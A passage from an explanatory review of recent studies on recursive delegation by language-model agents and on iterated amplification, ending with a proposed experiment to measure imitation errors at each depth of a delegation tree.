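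Other 2026 tests found similar losses. *DAR* (2026) tested models on applying written rules, such as an airline's policies. When GPT-5.1 worked recursively, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on the airline questions but barely changed on a set of yes-or-no questions. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared a single agent with one that could hand searches to other agents. The option to delegate lowered accuracy in 22 of 32 combinations of model and questions, and raised it in 7.

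Developers hadn't trained most of these models to delegate, but Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to do so in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. Their method rewards each call for solving its own task and, in some experiments, adds a bonus for the share of its subtasks that succeed. With the bonus weighted at 0.4, if a call solves its task and half its subtasks succeed, it earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep and solved tasks much harder than those they had trained on.

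This is good evidence that a model can learn to use a deep tree of recursive calls, but the model is rewarded for succeeding, not for asking what a person would ask. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), the calling agent writes the criteria for scoring a subtask before delegating it. This resembles approval-based amplification with a model in place of the human, H.

### The experiment that would test it directly

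The evidence on copying errors in imitative amplification is indirect, because none of these studies trained a model to imitate people who consult that same model and then measured its errors at each depth. The 2018 experiments measured accuracy by depth but used a program in place of H. Ought had real people divide up the work but didn't train a model to copy them.

One small experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer. They had a large model, Qwen3-Coder, solve problems by calling the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of the large model's runs. This resembles one round of training H′, because Qwen3-8B learned to copy a more capable system that had been calling it. Qwen3-8B's scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28%. But it was copying a model, not a human, and the researchers filtered the runs before training, so it wasn't learning to copy everything the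 large model did. They also didn't repeat the cycle.

A direct test would need H to answer questions at several levels of a tree with help from the current M. H would answer some of them twice, so that researchers could separate copying errors from H's own inconsistency. They could then replace H with H′ in one call at a time. They could estimate ε from how often H′ gave a worse answer than H, and α from how often that worse answer spoiled the answer above it. Replacing H in several calls at once would show whether the errors tend to occur together.
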